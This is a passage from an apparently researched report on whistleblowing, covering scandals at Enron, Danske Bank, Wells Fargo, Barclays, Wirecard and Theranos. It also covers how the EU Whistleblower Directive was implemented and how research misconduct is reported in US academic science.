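A committee of Enron's board, led by the law school dean William Powers, concluded in 2002 that the scope of the review had largely determined its result. Enron had also asked a lawyer about the risks of dismissing Watkins, but didn't dismiss her. A jury later convicted Lay of fraud, but a judge set the verdict aside because Lay died before he could appeal.

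Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, responded more seriously at first. On 27 December 2013 an employee of its Estonian branch emailed an executive board member and staff in Baltic banking, compliance and internal audit. The employee was Howard Wilkinson, according to a record from Danmarks Domstole, the Danish courts. Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018) says he alleged that the branch knowingly dealt with a company that had filed false accounts in Britain, and that a bank employee had helped the company replace them with another false set.

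Within six weeks, internal auditors had confirmed some of the allegations. A branch employee told three auditors that the branch did not identify customers' real owners because doing so could cause problems for the customers if the Russian authorities asked for information. The chief executive suggested considering whether to stop new business immediately and wind down the rest in a controlled way. The bank then stopped opening accounts for most new offshore customers.

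That spring, Danske's legal department hired an outside consultancy to investigate alleged misconduct, including by senior staff. Two executive board members overturned the decision. The legal department then asked compliance to close the matter, and gave it a list of allegations that omitted the claim that staff had colluded with customers. By mid-June compliance had verified five allegations and was still checking two. Another seven were unverified or only partly verified, and compliance planned very little further work on them. In October internal audit nonetheless endorsed a statement that the bank had investigated every allegation.

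The bank closed the Estonian branch's last non-resident accounts in early 2016, two years after Wilkinson's email. Non-resident customers produced 90% of the branch's pre-tax profit, which may help to explain the delay. In June 2014 the chief executive told the board that speeding up an exit from the Baltic business would be unwise because it could lower the sale price. About €200 billion passed through the non-resident accounts from 2007 until they closed, and Bruun & Hjejle expected a large part of the payments to prove suspicious.

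The bank also debated whether to tell regulators about Wilkinson's allegations. One email mentions an informal call to the Estonian regulator, but Bruun & Hjejle found no evidence of a report to any authority. The public learned only years later, from the newspaper Berlingske, that the warning had gone straight to top management. Hellweger's *Danske Bank has been ordered to pay hundreds of millions in Denmark* puts the eventual Danish penalty at 4.7 billion kroner ($671 million).

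The law firm Bruun & Hjejle, which investigated Danske, also advised the bank on other matters and openly declined to call its investigation impartial. The investigation's chronology is based on emails and minutes, so it deserves more weight than the conclusion that the board, the chairman and the chief executive had not breached their legal duties to the bank.

### Thousands of cases and one cause

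To meet sales targets, branch staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank's ethics line received reports about this, and the bank acted on many of them. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four independent directors oversaw, found that internal investigators seem to have worked without pressure from the business. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for such violations between January 2011 and March 2016. Its auditors were satisfied with the process because it caught and removed offenders.

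In August 2004 a manager in Wells Fargo's investigations unit reported that staff felt they couldn't meet their sales targets without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the targets. Two other banks had dismissed far fewer people after changing their sales incentives. The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and others, but a December memo to Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the retail bank, left out its findings. Wells Fargo didn't announce the end of the targets until September 2016, 12 years after the report.

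The board's audit committee received information from the ethics line in quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages. These listed sales violations alongside embezzlement and expense fraud, and did not mark sales violations as a major risk. In April 2015 Tolstedt told directors that ethics-line allegations about sales quality had fallen by 10% in 2014. She presented this as progress, though allegations can also fall because employees become less willing to report problems.

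A month later the board's risk committee wanted to know how many people the bank had dismissed for sales violations. A draft presentation put the figure at about 1% of regional bank employees in 2013 and 2014, but someone removed it during a conference call. None of the participants the lawyers interviewed remembered discussing it. The directors instead heard that one investigation had led to 230 dismissals. The bank's investigators had counted 2,522 dismissals and resignations over those two years, 11 times as many.

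The report was the board's own account of why it had not known, and its members had an interest in blaming managers. Bloxham (2017) judged in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the report had not identified the root causes. Still, emails and drafts support the finding about the missing figure. The directors also admitted that they should have demanded more detailed plans from management and pressed harder for Tolstedt's removal.

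The report's evidence on retaliation is weaker. A limited review had found no pattern of retaliation against staff who complained about sales practices, but it was unfinished, and only three of the 11 former employees the lawyers wanted to interview agreed to speak.

Federal investigators found retaliation in individual cases at Wells Fargo. OSHA (2017), a Labor Department agency, ordered the bank to pay $577,500 and reinstate a branch manager it had dismissed in 2011 after she reported that bankers were opening accounts without customers' knowledge. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Orders Wells Fargo to Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4 Million* (2017) describes a larger order for a manager who had told superiors about suspected fraud by two subordinates and called the ethics line. The bank planned to contest that order, and the case may not have involved unauthorised accounts. Other employees who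 heard about the dismissals would have had good reason to keep quiet, though two orders don't establish a pattern.

### Reports about the people in charge

In June 2016 the board of Barclays, a British bank, received an anonymous letter about a senior recruit. It also criticized how Jes Staley, the chief executive, had handled concerns about that person at a previous employer. The writer claimed to represent a shareholder. A second letter, apparently from Barclays employees, raised similar concerns. The compliance department opened cases on both letters and concluded that the allegations were unsubstantiated.

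Staley had meanwhile received a copy of the first letter. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018), a decision by Britain's financial conduct regulator, he asked the bank's security team on 28 June to identify the writer. Senior colleagues advised against this the next day, and the search stopped. Staley restarted it on 11 July without telling compliance. Security learned when and where the writer had bought the postage and how much it cost. The team then tried to obtain video of the purchase, but never identified the writer.

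British and American regulators gave different accounts of what Staley knew. The FCA accepted that Staley had misunderstood a conversation on 8 July and believed that compliance no longer treated the letter as a whistleblowing case. Hamblin (2019), in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*, reports that the New York regulator found that the head of the whistleblowing team had explicitly urged Staley not to look for the writers. Hamblin also reports that compliance had not written this advice down. That must have made the disagreement harder to resolve.

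British regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430, and New York fined Barclays $15 million. KYC360's *New Lessons from the Barclays Whistleblowing Case* (2019) explains that the bank had a well-resourced whistleblowing team but no procedure for reports that implicated senior management. Directors and the most senior managers were also exempt from whistleblowing training. Orrick (2018) notes that the bank later introduced procedures to keep reports from the people they concerned.

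The board learned of the search for the writer from another internal report in January 2017 and ordered an independent investigation. An internal warning about a chief executive can therefore succeed, at least when directors are willing to act on it.

At Wirecard, a German payments company, an executive gained control of the investigation. In early 2018 finance staff in Singapore told Pav Gill, the company's senior lawyer for Asia, that a manager had shown colleagues how to fake transactions. Gill took their evidence to legal and compliance officials at head office. The company hired a Singapore law firm, Rajah & Tann, whose preliminary report described evidence of forgery and false accounting. By Gill's account, Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, then took charge of the inquiry, and the company forced Gill out that September. Prosecutors later accused Marsalek of helping to run the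 fraud.

Gill's mother contacted journalists, and the Financial Times published the allegations in early 2019. In response, the German regulator temporarily banned bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's reporters. Going outside the company did not bring a quick remedy either. Wirecard became insolvent in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion of its supposed cash probably did not exist.

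### Theranos

Theranos was a private Californian company that claimed it could run hundreds of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003 and promoted the tests as a way to detect disease early and save lives. The company raised more than $700 million from investors. According to the SEC's 2018 complaint, Theranos used its own device for only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests it offered and ran most patient tests on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified.

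Outsiders could not easily check Theranos's claims because the company treated its methods as trade secrets and published very little about them in scientific journals. In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company, describes how employees signed strict confidentiality agreements and managers discouraged teams from discussing their work with one another. This kind of secrecy makes it harder for employees to recognize a problem worth reporting, because someone who sees one strange result may not learn that colleagues on other teams have seen many more.

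Two recent graduates on the staff, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, still saw problems that worried them. The device often failed routine quality checks, in which staff test a sample whose correct result they already know. Staff could also discard readings that differed from the rest, which made the device seem more consistent than it was.

Their most serious concern was proficiency testing, in which laboratories test samples from an outside body the same way they test patients' samples, and the body checks the results for accuracy. Theranos reported results from commercial machines, even for tests that it ran on its own device for patients. Shultz described the practice to New York's health department under a false name, and an official replied that it amounted to cheating.

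Shultz raised his concerns with Holmes in person and then, in April 2014, by email. Holmes passed the email to Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, who replied by attacking Shultz's understanding of statistics and laboratory science. Cheung took her concerns to Balwani, who questioned her qualifications. Both employees resigned. Holmes and Balwani had promoted the technology and had the most to lose if the complaints were true, so neither could judge them impartially.

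Shultz also had more direct access to the board than any hotline could have given him. His grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, was a director, and Shultz and Cheung explained the problems to him over dinner. The elder Shultz did not believe them. According to Carreyrou, he thought medical helicopters and operating theatres were already using the device, which the two employees knew was false.

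The other directors would also have struggled to judge the complaint. In 2014 they included another former secretary of state, a former defence secretary, retired military commanders and a former chief executive of Wells Fargo. One had been a heart surgeon, but none was an expert in blood testing. A hotline to this board would have sent the same complaint to people who depended on Holmes to explain it.

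Theranos's directors could have checked the device without deciding whom to trust. They could have asked an outside laboratory to split each patient's blood sample, test one half on ordinary machines, and compare the results with those from the Theranos device on the other half. A competent recipient of the warnings would have known to ask for this comparison.

Even a board that believed the complaint might have struggled to act. Carreyrou describes an earlier warning in 2008, when two executives told directors that Holmes had given the board inflated revenue forecasts. The directors decided to replace her as chief executive, but she changed their minds in a meeting of about two hours and soon dismissed both executives. By 2014 Holmes held almost all the voting rights, so the directors could no longer remove her.

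Shultz and Cheung faced legal threats after they left. In 2015, Theranos suspected that Shultz was speaking to Carreyrou, and two of its lawyers confronted him at his grandfather's house. He refused to sign the statement they wanted, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Cheung received a letter threatening her with a lawsuit for disclosing trade secrets. The Sarbanes-Oxley protections described earlier mainly cover listed companies, so they offered little help to employees of a private company who were worried about patients.

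In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. About four months later its inspectors reported that one of the company's laboratories put patients in immediate jeopardy. Internal warnings had achieved nothing visible in the 17 months before her letter. The Journal published its first article that October, so Cheung's letter was not the only cause of what followed. But the inspectors could demand records that the company had no duty to show anyone else.

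Theranos cancelled or corrected tens of thousands of test results and closed in 2018. In 2022 juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of defrauding investors. Balwani's jury also convicted him of defrauding patients, but Holmes's jury acquitted her of those charges.

### The successes that nobody writes about

These six cases are famous mainly because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often internal warnings fail. Danske's own records include some of the cases that such a list leaves out. The bank disclosed that staff sent four reports through its whistleblower system in 2013. Three led to changes in procedures or more attention from management, and the fourth was still under investigation. Wilkinson's warning became the subject of court cases and newspaper investigations, while the other three were summarized in one sentence of a corporate responsibility report.

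The same bias affects what these cases show about the press. Outsiders helped expose five of the six, but problems that companies fix quietly seldom become public scandals. We can't infer that going to a journalist works better than reporting internally without also counting the people journalists ignored.

The memorable features of Theranos are warning signs of fraud only if they are more common in fraudulent start-ups than in honest ones. Suppose 80% of fraudulent start-ups have strict confidentiality agreements and a founder with a grand mission. If 80% of honest start-ups have them too, these features don't help an investor tell the two apart. They may still make a fraud harder to stop once it has begun, but one company is weak evidence for that.

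Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The accusations that reached Lay and Danske's executives turned out to be largely right, but Barclays' investigators rejected the allegations in the letters it received. A manager reading a new complaint doesn't yet know whether it is true. It is fair to criticize Enron and Danske for limiting the inquiries that could have shown whether the accusations were true.

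### What a formal channel cannot do alone

These cases show that a formal channel does not guarantee a proper response. Wells Fargo had an ethics line and independent investigators, Danske had a whistleblower system, and Barclays had a dedicated team. These arrangements did not stop senior people from withholding figures, cancelling an inquiry or pursuing the writer of a warning. This limitation is serious because the fraud surveys found that frauds by executives are typically the most expensive.

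The Barclays board learned of its chief executive's conduct from inside the bank, so the cases don't show that hotlines are useless against leaders. Not all six warnings were hotline reports, since Watkins and Shultz went directly to top executives. Their experience is more useful as evidence about what happens after a report arrives, and a hotline would have changed little about that.

In most of these cases, someone with a stake in the outcome controlled the response to the warning. Companies can remove some of that control in advance by barring a law firm from reviewing deals it helped arrange, requiring approval from a committee of independent directors before any inquiry into senior staff is cancelled, and letting investigators report their totals directly to the board. These rules address the failures at Enron, Danske and Wells Fargo respectively, though it is impossible to know whether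 they would have been enough. At Theranos, the board would also have needed a technical adviser who did not work for Holmes, and the votes to overrule her.

A company can check part of this cheaply by extending Soltes's method of sending invented reports. Its directors could submit one that accuses the chief executive, then trace who opens it, who chooses the investigator and who can close the case. If the chief executive can do any of these, the directors will have found the fault before someone files a real report against the chief executive.

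## What happened when the European Union made internal channels compulsory

The European Union adopted its Whistleblower Directive in October 2019. The directive sets minimum terms that each member state must write into its own law, including a requirement that most employers with 50 or more workers have an internal reporting channel. Because the 27 member states changed their laws at different times, researchers have an unusually good chance to find out what compulsory channels achieve. However, reviews by official bodies and campaigners mostly assess the wording of the laws or collect opinions about them.

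### What employers must do

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires private employers with 50 or more workers, and most public bodies, to have an internal reporting channel. Many financial firms need one whatever their size. Governments can extend the duty to smaller firms whose work puts the environment or public health at risk, and can exempt small municipalities.

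The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days, put an impartial person or department in charge of following it up, and give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. "Feedback" means telling the reporter what the employer has done or plans to do, and why, so the investigation itself can take longer. The three-month limit isn't very demanding, since the median closure time among Europe-based organisations in NAVEX's data was 51 days in 2025.

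Only authorised staff may learn who made a report, or see details that could identify the reporter, unless the reporter agrees or a law requires disclosure in an official investigation or trial. Each EU country decides whether employers must accept anonymous reports.

The Directive protects employees whether they report to their employer or go straight to a public authority. In the United States, *Digital Realty* denied the stronger remedy to people who had complained only to managers. European governments must encourage people to report internally first, but only where the employer can deal with the problem effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. Employers can't use contracts to remove these rights, so a confidentiality agreement like those at Theranos would not block a report that the Directive covers.

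The Directive also shifts the burden of proof in retaliation cases. Suppose the technician reports the altered test results in March and loses a promotion in June. In court, the technician has to prove only that the report and the harm happened. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for the decision. This could help many people, but Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, worry that the wording is loose enough for an employer to put forward some other reason.

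Protection applies to reports about breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, public health, financial services and data protection. The technician's report would probably qualify. Most personnel complaints would not, although such complaints make up half of the reports at the median Europe-based organisation in NAVEX's data. Countries can extend protection beyond this minimum. Denmark's law also covers sexual harassment and other serious harassment at work, according to the *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026) by the EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups.

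Article 87 of the EU's AI Act added breaches of the Act to the list covered by the Whistleblower Directive, with effect from 2 August 2026. Before then, an AI company with at least 50 workers in the EU already needed an internal channel, but the Directive did not guarantee protection to an employee whose report concerned only the AI Act.

These duties address some of what went wrong in the six scandals. An impartial investigator might have served Enron better than the law firm that had worked on its deals. However, the required procedures don't stop senior executives from cancelling an inquiry, as two did at Danske. The Directive requires countries to punish retaliation, breaches of confidentiality and attempts to hinder reporting. It does not expressly require a penalty for having no channel, though Denmark chose to add that penalty.

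### Late laws and faulty laws

Governments had until 17 December 2021 to pass their laws, but could give private employers with 50 to 249 workers until 17 December 2023 to set up a channel. According to the European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024), only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had completed their laws by the first deadline. Another eight countries finished in 2022 and 13 in 2023. Estonia and Poland came last, in 2024.

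The Commission took six countries to court over the delay. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025) reports that judges ordered Germany to pay €34 million, the Czech Republic €2.3 million, Hungary €1.75 million, Estonia €500,000 and Luxembourg €375,000. Estonia also had to pay €1,500 for each day it remained in breach after the judgment. The Court had ruled on Poland separately in April 2024. All these penalties were imposed on governments for being late, so they are not evidence of whether any employer had a working hotline.

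The European Commission also found that most countries' laws had mistakes in the rules for internal channels, such as the duty to follow up diligently or the time limits. Several countries wrongly required employees to report internally first, or let them go straight to an authority only in certain circumstances. Several weakened the new burden of proof, and one applied it for only two years. The requirement to report internally first may do the most damage. If Berger and Lee are right that the threat of an external report pushes managers to fix problems, delaying that report weakens the internal channel too.

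Campaigners reached similar conclusions. *Raising the Floor* (Devine, Feinstein and colleagues, 2026) scored all 27 national laws against 20 standards of good practice. The scores averaged 14.2 and ranged from 10 to 18, according to *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026). The laws did well on who counts as a whistleblower and badly on compensation and on help while a case is pending. Nowers also summarises *How Effective is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026), which found that penalties range from €15 to €1 million and that authorities rarely impose them.

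By April 2026 the Commission had not acted on the faults identified in its 2024 report, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). It did act when Slovakia moved to abolish its whistleblower authority. Pravda's *Brusel ukončil konanie proti Slovensku po zrušení zmien v ochrane oznamovateľov* reports that the Commission closed the case after Slovakia scrapped the changes.

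The Directive required the Commission to assess the effect of the national laws by December 2025, but the Commission later gave itself until 2026. The evaluation was still running on 27 November 2026, when national experts met in Brussels with the preliminary findings of its supporting study on their agenda, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission. Any proposal to amend the Directive would normally wait for that evaluation. Nowers and Terracol expect business groups to ask for the threshold to rise from 50 workers to 250.

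EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* highlights small firms' lack of money and expertise, and recommends exploring channels that several firms or a whole sector could share. At NAVEX's 2025 median for Europe-based organisations that log only phone and web reports (0.50 per 100 employees), a firm with 100 workers would expect one report every two years, too few for anyone there to become a good investigator. But this is a better argument for sharing investigators than for abolishing the channel, since the Directive already lets firms of this size share them.

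### One channel for a whole group

Only companies with at most 249 workers may share investigators, which has caused a dispute over corporate groups. As the European Commission reads the Directive, if a group has subsidiaries with 3,000, 800 and 120 workers, the first two each need their own channel and only the third may pool its resources. A few countries have let groups run a single channel at the parent company. The Commission considers this incorrect because it makes the channel more distant and less accessible for the people who might use it.

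Companies have a reasonable case for a central channel. A subsidiary with 300 workers would probably receive only one or two phone and web reports a year, so a central team would have far more practice handling them. Local investigators may also work for the person under suspicion. At Danske, the alleged misconduct involved staff at the Estonian branch, and Wilkinson sent the warning to head office.

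The opposite danger is that head office is itself the problem, which makes a channel that leads only there useless. At Wirecard, by Gill's account, an executive at head office took over the inquiry.

The Commission objects to groups that have *only* a central channel, so a company can offer both a central and a local one and let employees choose. Based on these two cases, that seems the best arrangement, provided that neither office can close a case against its own managers. It costs more, although an outside provider may run the local channel.

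### What the reporting figures show

All 27 EU countries now have a whistleblowing law. Nowers and Terracol count only eight that had a comprehensive one before. They also think internal channels have become much more common, and they mention evidence from some countries that the number of reports has risen, but they give no figures.

A new channel may still exist only on paper. Nowers describes VoiceGuard, a research project that interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals in six countries and concluded that internal channels often amount to "compliance theatre". Luxembourg was the exception, where 80% of respondents thought their report had been handled professionally. If those respondents were all among the 16 whistleblowers, there were only five or ten of them. Interviews like these can show how channels fail, but not how many do.

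NAVEX has much more data, but its figures for Europe have changed between editions. The table gives the median number of reports per 100 employees.

| Organisations and edition | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe-based, earlier edition | 0.53 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Europe-based, 2026 edition | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| North America-based, 2026 edition | 1.65 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.86 |

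NAVEX published both European figures for 2023 after the year had ended, so the difference must come from which records it used or how it sorted them. It may have added or dropped customers, for example, or reclassified where some of them are based. Europe accounts for only about 5% of the reports in the database, so a few changes could move the median a long way. If five companies have rates of 0.20, 0.40, 0.63, 0.90 and 1.50, the median is 0.63. Adding two companies with rates of 0.30 and 0.49 in a later edition lowers the median to 0.49, even though reporting at the original five has not fallen.

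Combining growth rates from different editions gives the wrong answer. The earlier edition shows a rise of 19% in 2023 and the next a rise of 37% in 2024, which would compound to 63% over the two years. The 2026 edition shows a rise of only 26% over the same period, with a fall in 2023, the year in which 13 countries completed their laws.

In the 2026 edition, the median rose by 45% in Europe and 13% in North America from 2022 to 2025. The absolute increases were almost the same, at 0.24 reports per 100 employees in Europe and 0.21 in North America, so the Directive may not explain Europe's larger percentage rise. To judge whether it does, we would have to know whether, without the Directive, European reporting would have grown by the same percentage as North American reporting or by the same amount.

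The two groups also don match the firms the law covers. A British company counts as European but is outside the EU, while an American company's German subsidiary must obey the Directive but counts as North American. The firms that the mandate affected most are nearly absent from the data. Under NAVEX's ten-report rule, a firm with 249 workers is included only if it receives at least four reports per 100 employees, five times the European median.

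Better record-keeping could also explain some of the rise, since the Directive requires employers to record every report. In 2025 the median was 0.95 at Europe-based organisations that logged reports from every route, and 0.50 at those that logged only phone and web reports.

Publicity is another possible cause. Denmark's law took effect in December 2021. The country relaunched its national external scheme under a new brand in 2023, and reports to it rose significantly in 2024. The EESC notes that the scheme's operator linked the rise to greater public awareness.

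### How to isolate the law's effect

Researchers could use the delays that annoyed the Commission to compare countries where the law had taken effect with countries where it had not yet done so, as Johnson and colleagues did with American states.

Sweden, for instance, had its law by the end of 2021, while Germany completed its law in 2023, so 2022 offers a comparison.

The researchers would have to compare each country that adopts a law only with countries that still have none. Suppose a law adds 0.1 reports per 100 employees in its first year and another 0.2 in its second, as staff come to trust it. If the researchers subtracted an early country's second-year gain from a late country's first-year gain, the law would seem to reduce reporting by 0.1, although it increased reporting in both countries.

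The dates also need checking, because the Commission lists Denmark among the countries that completed their laws in 2022, but the Danish law was in force before then. France had protected whistleblowers since 2016, so the Directive changed less there. Multinationals may also have set up channels everywhere as soon as the first country required one, which would hide part of the effect.

Even a perfect comparison of countries couldn't isolate the effect of internal channels, because each law introduced them together with external channels and protection from retaliation. Researchers could isolate it by comparing firms just above and just below the 50-worker threshold. A worker at a firm with 45 employees has the same protection from retaliation as one at a firm with 55, but only the larger firm must have an internal channel. Where governments used the later deadline for smaller firms, researchers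 could also compare firms just above and just below 250 workers during 2022 and 2023. They would need to leave out financial firms, which the threshold doesn't exempt, and check whether employers were stopping at 49 workers to avoid the duty.

Reports would be a poor measure in this test because a firm without a channel may have nowhere to record them. Violations found in random food-safety inspections would be better. If inspectors found serious violations at 20% of firms just below the threshold, researchers would need about 900 firms on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%, and about 6,000 on each side to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 18%. Workplace injuries would be less suitable because workers' health and safety lies outside the Directive's minimum scope.

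The EU has no official count of internal reports. Member states must send the Commission statistics only on reports made to public authorities, and only if they hold those statistics centrally. Slovenia also requires employers that must have an internal channel to tell its Commission for the Prevention of Corruption (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije) by 1 March each year about all the reports they received in the previous year. If employers with no reports also file, those records would include the channels that received no reports, which vendors' data leave out.

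## How misconduct reporting works in academic science

A biologist who suspects a colleague of inventing data may be one of only a few people who understand the experiment well enough to judge it. The others probably work in the same small team. The team's head writes the biologist's references, decides whose names go on papers and controls the grant that pays the salaries. The suspicion may also be mistaken, because an honest error or a defensible decision to discard some measurements can also produce an odd result. Staff at frontier AI labs work in similar conditions, so science is in some ways a closer comparison for them than a bank or a retailer.

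Scientists often keep unfinished work private to protect their credit or intellectual property. The Online Ethics Center's *Topics* guide to whistleblowing therefore argues that misconduct will come to light only if someone close to the project reports it.

### From an allegation to a federal finding

The main American system covers research funded by the Public Health Service, including all work funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Misconduct means fabrication (inventing data), falsification (altering or omitting data so that the record is wrong) or plagiarism. The researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest errors and differences of opinion don't count.

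The university investigates its own staff, and a federal agency, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), reviews the result. The current rule, in eCFR's *Responsibilities of Institutions* and eCFR's *Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, sets out four stages:

1. **Assessment.** A university official decides whether the allegation fits the definition, concerns research that the rule covers, and is credible and specific enough to check.
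2. **Inquiry.** The university secures the relevant records and takes a first look at the evidence, normally within 90 days.
3. **Investigation.** This must begin within 30 days and finish within another 180, unless ORI grants an extension. Investigators examine the records and interview the accuser, the accused and other witnesses. A senior official then decides whether misconduct occurred.
4. **Federal review.** ORI checks the file, can send it back for more work, and may make its own finding. The government can then restrict or supervise the researcher's grants.

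The inquiry and investigation can take 300 days without an extension, compared with a median of 28 days to close a case in NAVEX's corporate data. Some cases take far longer. Retraction Watch's *ORI sanction and news coverage prompts sleuthing, retraction* reports that in May 2025 a judge backed a 15-year ban on federal funding for a former Rice University scientist, more than a decade after the accusation.

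The accused learns much more about the case than the accuser does. The university must give the accused the inquiry report, the draft investigation report and transcripts of the witness interviews. It does not have to tell the accuser whether the inquiry led to an investigation. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, by contrast, entitles an employee to feedback within three months. People who could lose their careers need to see the evidence against them, but in a team of five, a transcript will often reveal who complained.

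The government revised this rule in 2024, for the first time since 2005. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) took effect on 1 January 2025, and universities had to comply from 1 January 2026. The Office of Research Integrity (2024) gave them until 30 April 2026 to submit their new policies. The revision extended the time for an inquiry from 60 days to 90. It also made clear that universities must keep a record of their reasons for dismissing an allegation at the first stage, so that the office can check them later.

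ORI dropped a proposal that would have let it publish notices of university investigations even when it made no finding itself. As a result, a university can conclude that a researcher committed misconduct without the public ever hearing of it. Critics had called the proposal overreach and a breach of confidentiality. Most comments on the draft rule came from the organisations it regulates, with 123 institutions and 46 individuals commenting. More defensibly, ORI also dropped a plan to make universities transcribe early-stage interviews, partly because transcription might discourage people from reporting.

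### Universities investigating their own grant winners

A university has a financial interest in the outcome of these investigations. Suppose a researcher wins a hypothetical government grant of $1 million a year for five years, plus $500,000 a year for the university's overheads. A finding of misconduct could cost the university much of that $2.5 million in overheads, and the government might also try to recover money already spent. The finding would probably also hurt the university's reputation and its ability to recruit.

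The rule bars people with unresolved personal, professional or financial conflicts of interest from running a case. A committee of professors with no ties to the accused still reports to a university that benefits from the grant, but that financial interest does not by itself break the rule. If a university does break the rule, ORI can have the government take over its cases and can withdraw the assurance it needs to receive funding.

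ORI's review gives science a second opinion that most corporate hotlines lack, although it rarely ends in a federal finding. Martin and Merrill (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, report that ORI received 713 allegations in 2024 and closed 119 cases. Six ended in a finding of misconduct and 31 in no finding. ORI closed the other 82 before an investigation or declined to pursue them. It substantiated 16% of the remaining 37 cases, compared with 44% at the median organisation in NAVEX's data.

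The Office of Research Integrity's *2025 ORI Annual Report* (2026) lists 446 allegations, 177 closures and two findings of misconduct. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) put the usual number of findings at about ten a year and noted that the drop had drawn attention to ORI's staffing cuts and leadership changes.

These numbers don't show that nearly all the accusations were false, because a university's own finding still stands when ORI makes none. A former ORI director also pointed out in Retraction Watch's *ORI has released just two misconduct findings this year* that the office's output depends on how complex its cases are and whether the allegations concern misconduct at all.

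### How much misconduct scientists see

Titus, Wells and Rhoades surveyed NIH-funded scientists in 2006 for *Repairing research integrity* (*Nature*, 2008). Of the 2,212 respondents, from 605 institutions, 8.7% had seen or had direct evidence of suspected misconduct in their own department in the previous three years. University officials had received reports of 58% of the incidents, while 37% had gone unreported. This 58% reporting rate is within the range found in surveys of business employees.

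The respondents described about three incidents per 100 people a year. About half of the scientists contacted had not replied, so the researchers halved the rate in case those people had seen nothing. They applied the halved rate to about 155,000 NIH-funded scientists and estimated 2,325 possible cases a year, of which 1,350 were reported (Gill 2008, *US research fraud poll sparks alarm*). But ORI saw an average of only 24 cases a year (Fisher 2008, *Survey*). If both figures are right, fewer than two in 100 reported incidents reached the federal government.

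The true gap is probably smaller, because this method counts an incident once for each scientist who saw it. If each incident had three witnesses, the 1,350 reports would describe 450 incidents, and ORI would have seen about 5% of them. Some suspicions must also have been wrong, and universities did not have to tell ORI about every allegation they dismissed early. Even so, most reports seem to have gone no further than the university, and ORI was unlikely to review the university's decision.

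Other surveys ask scientists about their own conduct. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined earlier surveys and found that 1.97% of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once (95% confidence interval 0.86–4.45%). When asked about colleagues, 14.12% said they knew of falsification. Some scientists presumably lied about themselves, but the second figure could be higher even if everyone told the truth, because several people can know about the same offender. Each offender would then need to be known to about seven respondents, which is plausible over a whole career.

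Gopalakrishna and colleagues found higher rates when they surveyed 6,813 researchers across all fields in the Netherlands for *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (2022). About 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years, and 4.2% had falsified it. The survey used chance to disguise individual answers, as the harassment survey in Bangladesh did. This may explain why the rates are more than twice Fanelli's, although the two studies also covered different countries and periods.

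Misconduct was less common among Dutch researchers who thought reviewers would probably detect it. This fits the idea that the risk of exposure deters cheating, but honest researchers may have more faith in reviewers.

### What happens to accusers and the accused

In the 1990s the Research Triangle Institute, a non-profit research organisation, ran two surveys for the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), one of 68 whistleblowers in closed cases and one of 54 scientists cleared of misconduct. The table draws on the *ORI Annual Report 1995* (1996), ORI's report on the cleared scientists, and the Los Angeles Times' *A Question of Integrity*.

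| Consequence | Whistleblowers | Accused but cleared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one negative consequence | 69% | 60% |
| Serious consequence, such as losing a job or being denied promotion or a pay rise | 25% | 17% |
| Ostracism by colleagues | About 25% | 21% |
| Less research funding | About 20% | 17% |

Despite these risks, 68% of the whistleblowers said they would make another allegation, and another 12% said they probably would. Even among those who had suffered severe consequences, more than half would do it again. About 62% thought that reporting had been broadly neutral for their careers and personal lives, while 28% thought it had been harmful. They most often blamed university officials for the most serious consequences. Whistleblowers suffered whether or not investigators upheld the allegation.

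Office of Research Integrity figures show that 39% of the cleared scientists thought the accusation had harmed their career, and 78% thought it had damaged their mental health. Among those whose cases became public, 93% suffered some negative consequence, compared with 47% of the others. Lubalin and Matheson (1999), in *The fallout*, compared the two surveys and concluded that whistleblowers fared worse while a case was open, but that the accused suffered more lasting damage to their health and self-esteem. They recommended acting promptly and limiting access to information to help both groups.

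The surveys are small and old, and they rely on self-reports. They cover only cases that reached ORI's files, so they leave out anyone who complained to a lab head and then gave up. Like surveys of perceived retaliation in business, they have no comparison group of people who saw misconduct and kept quiet.

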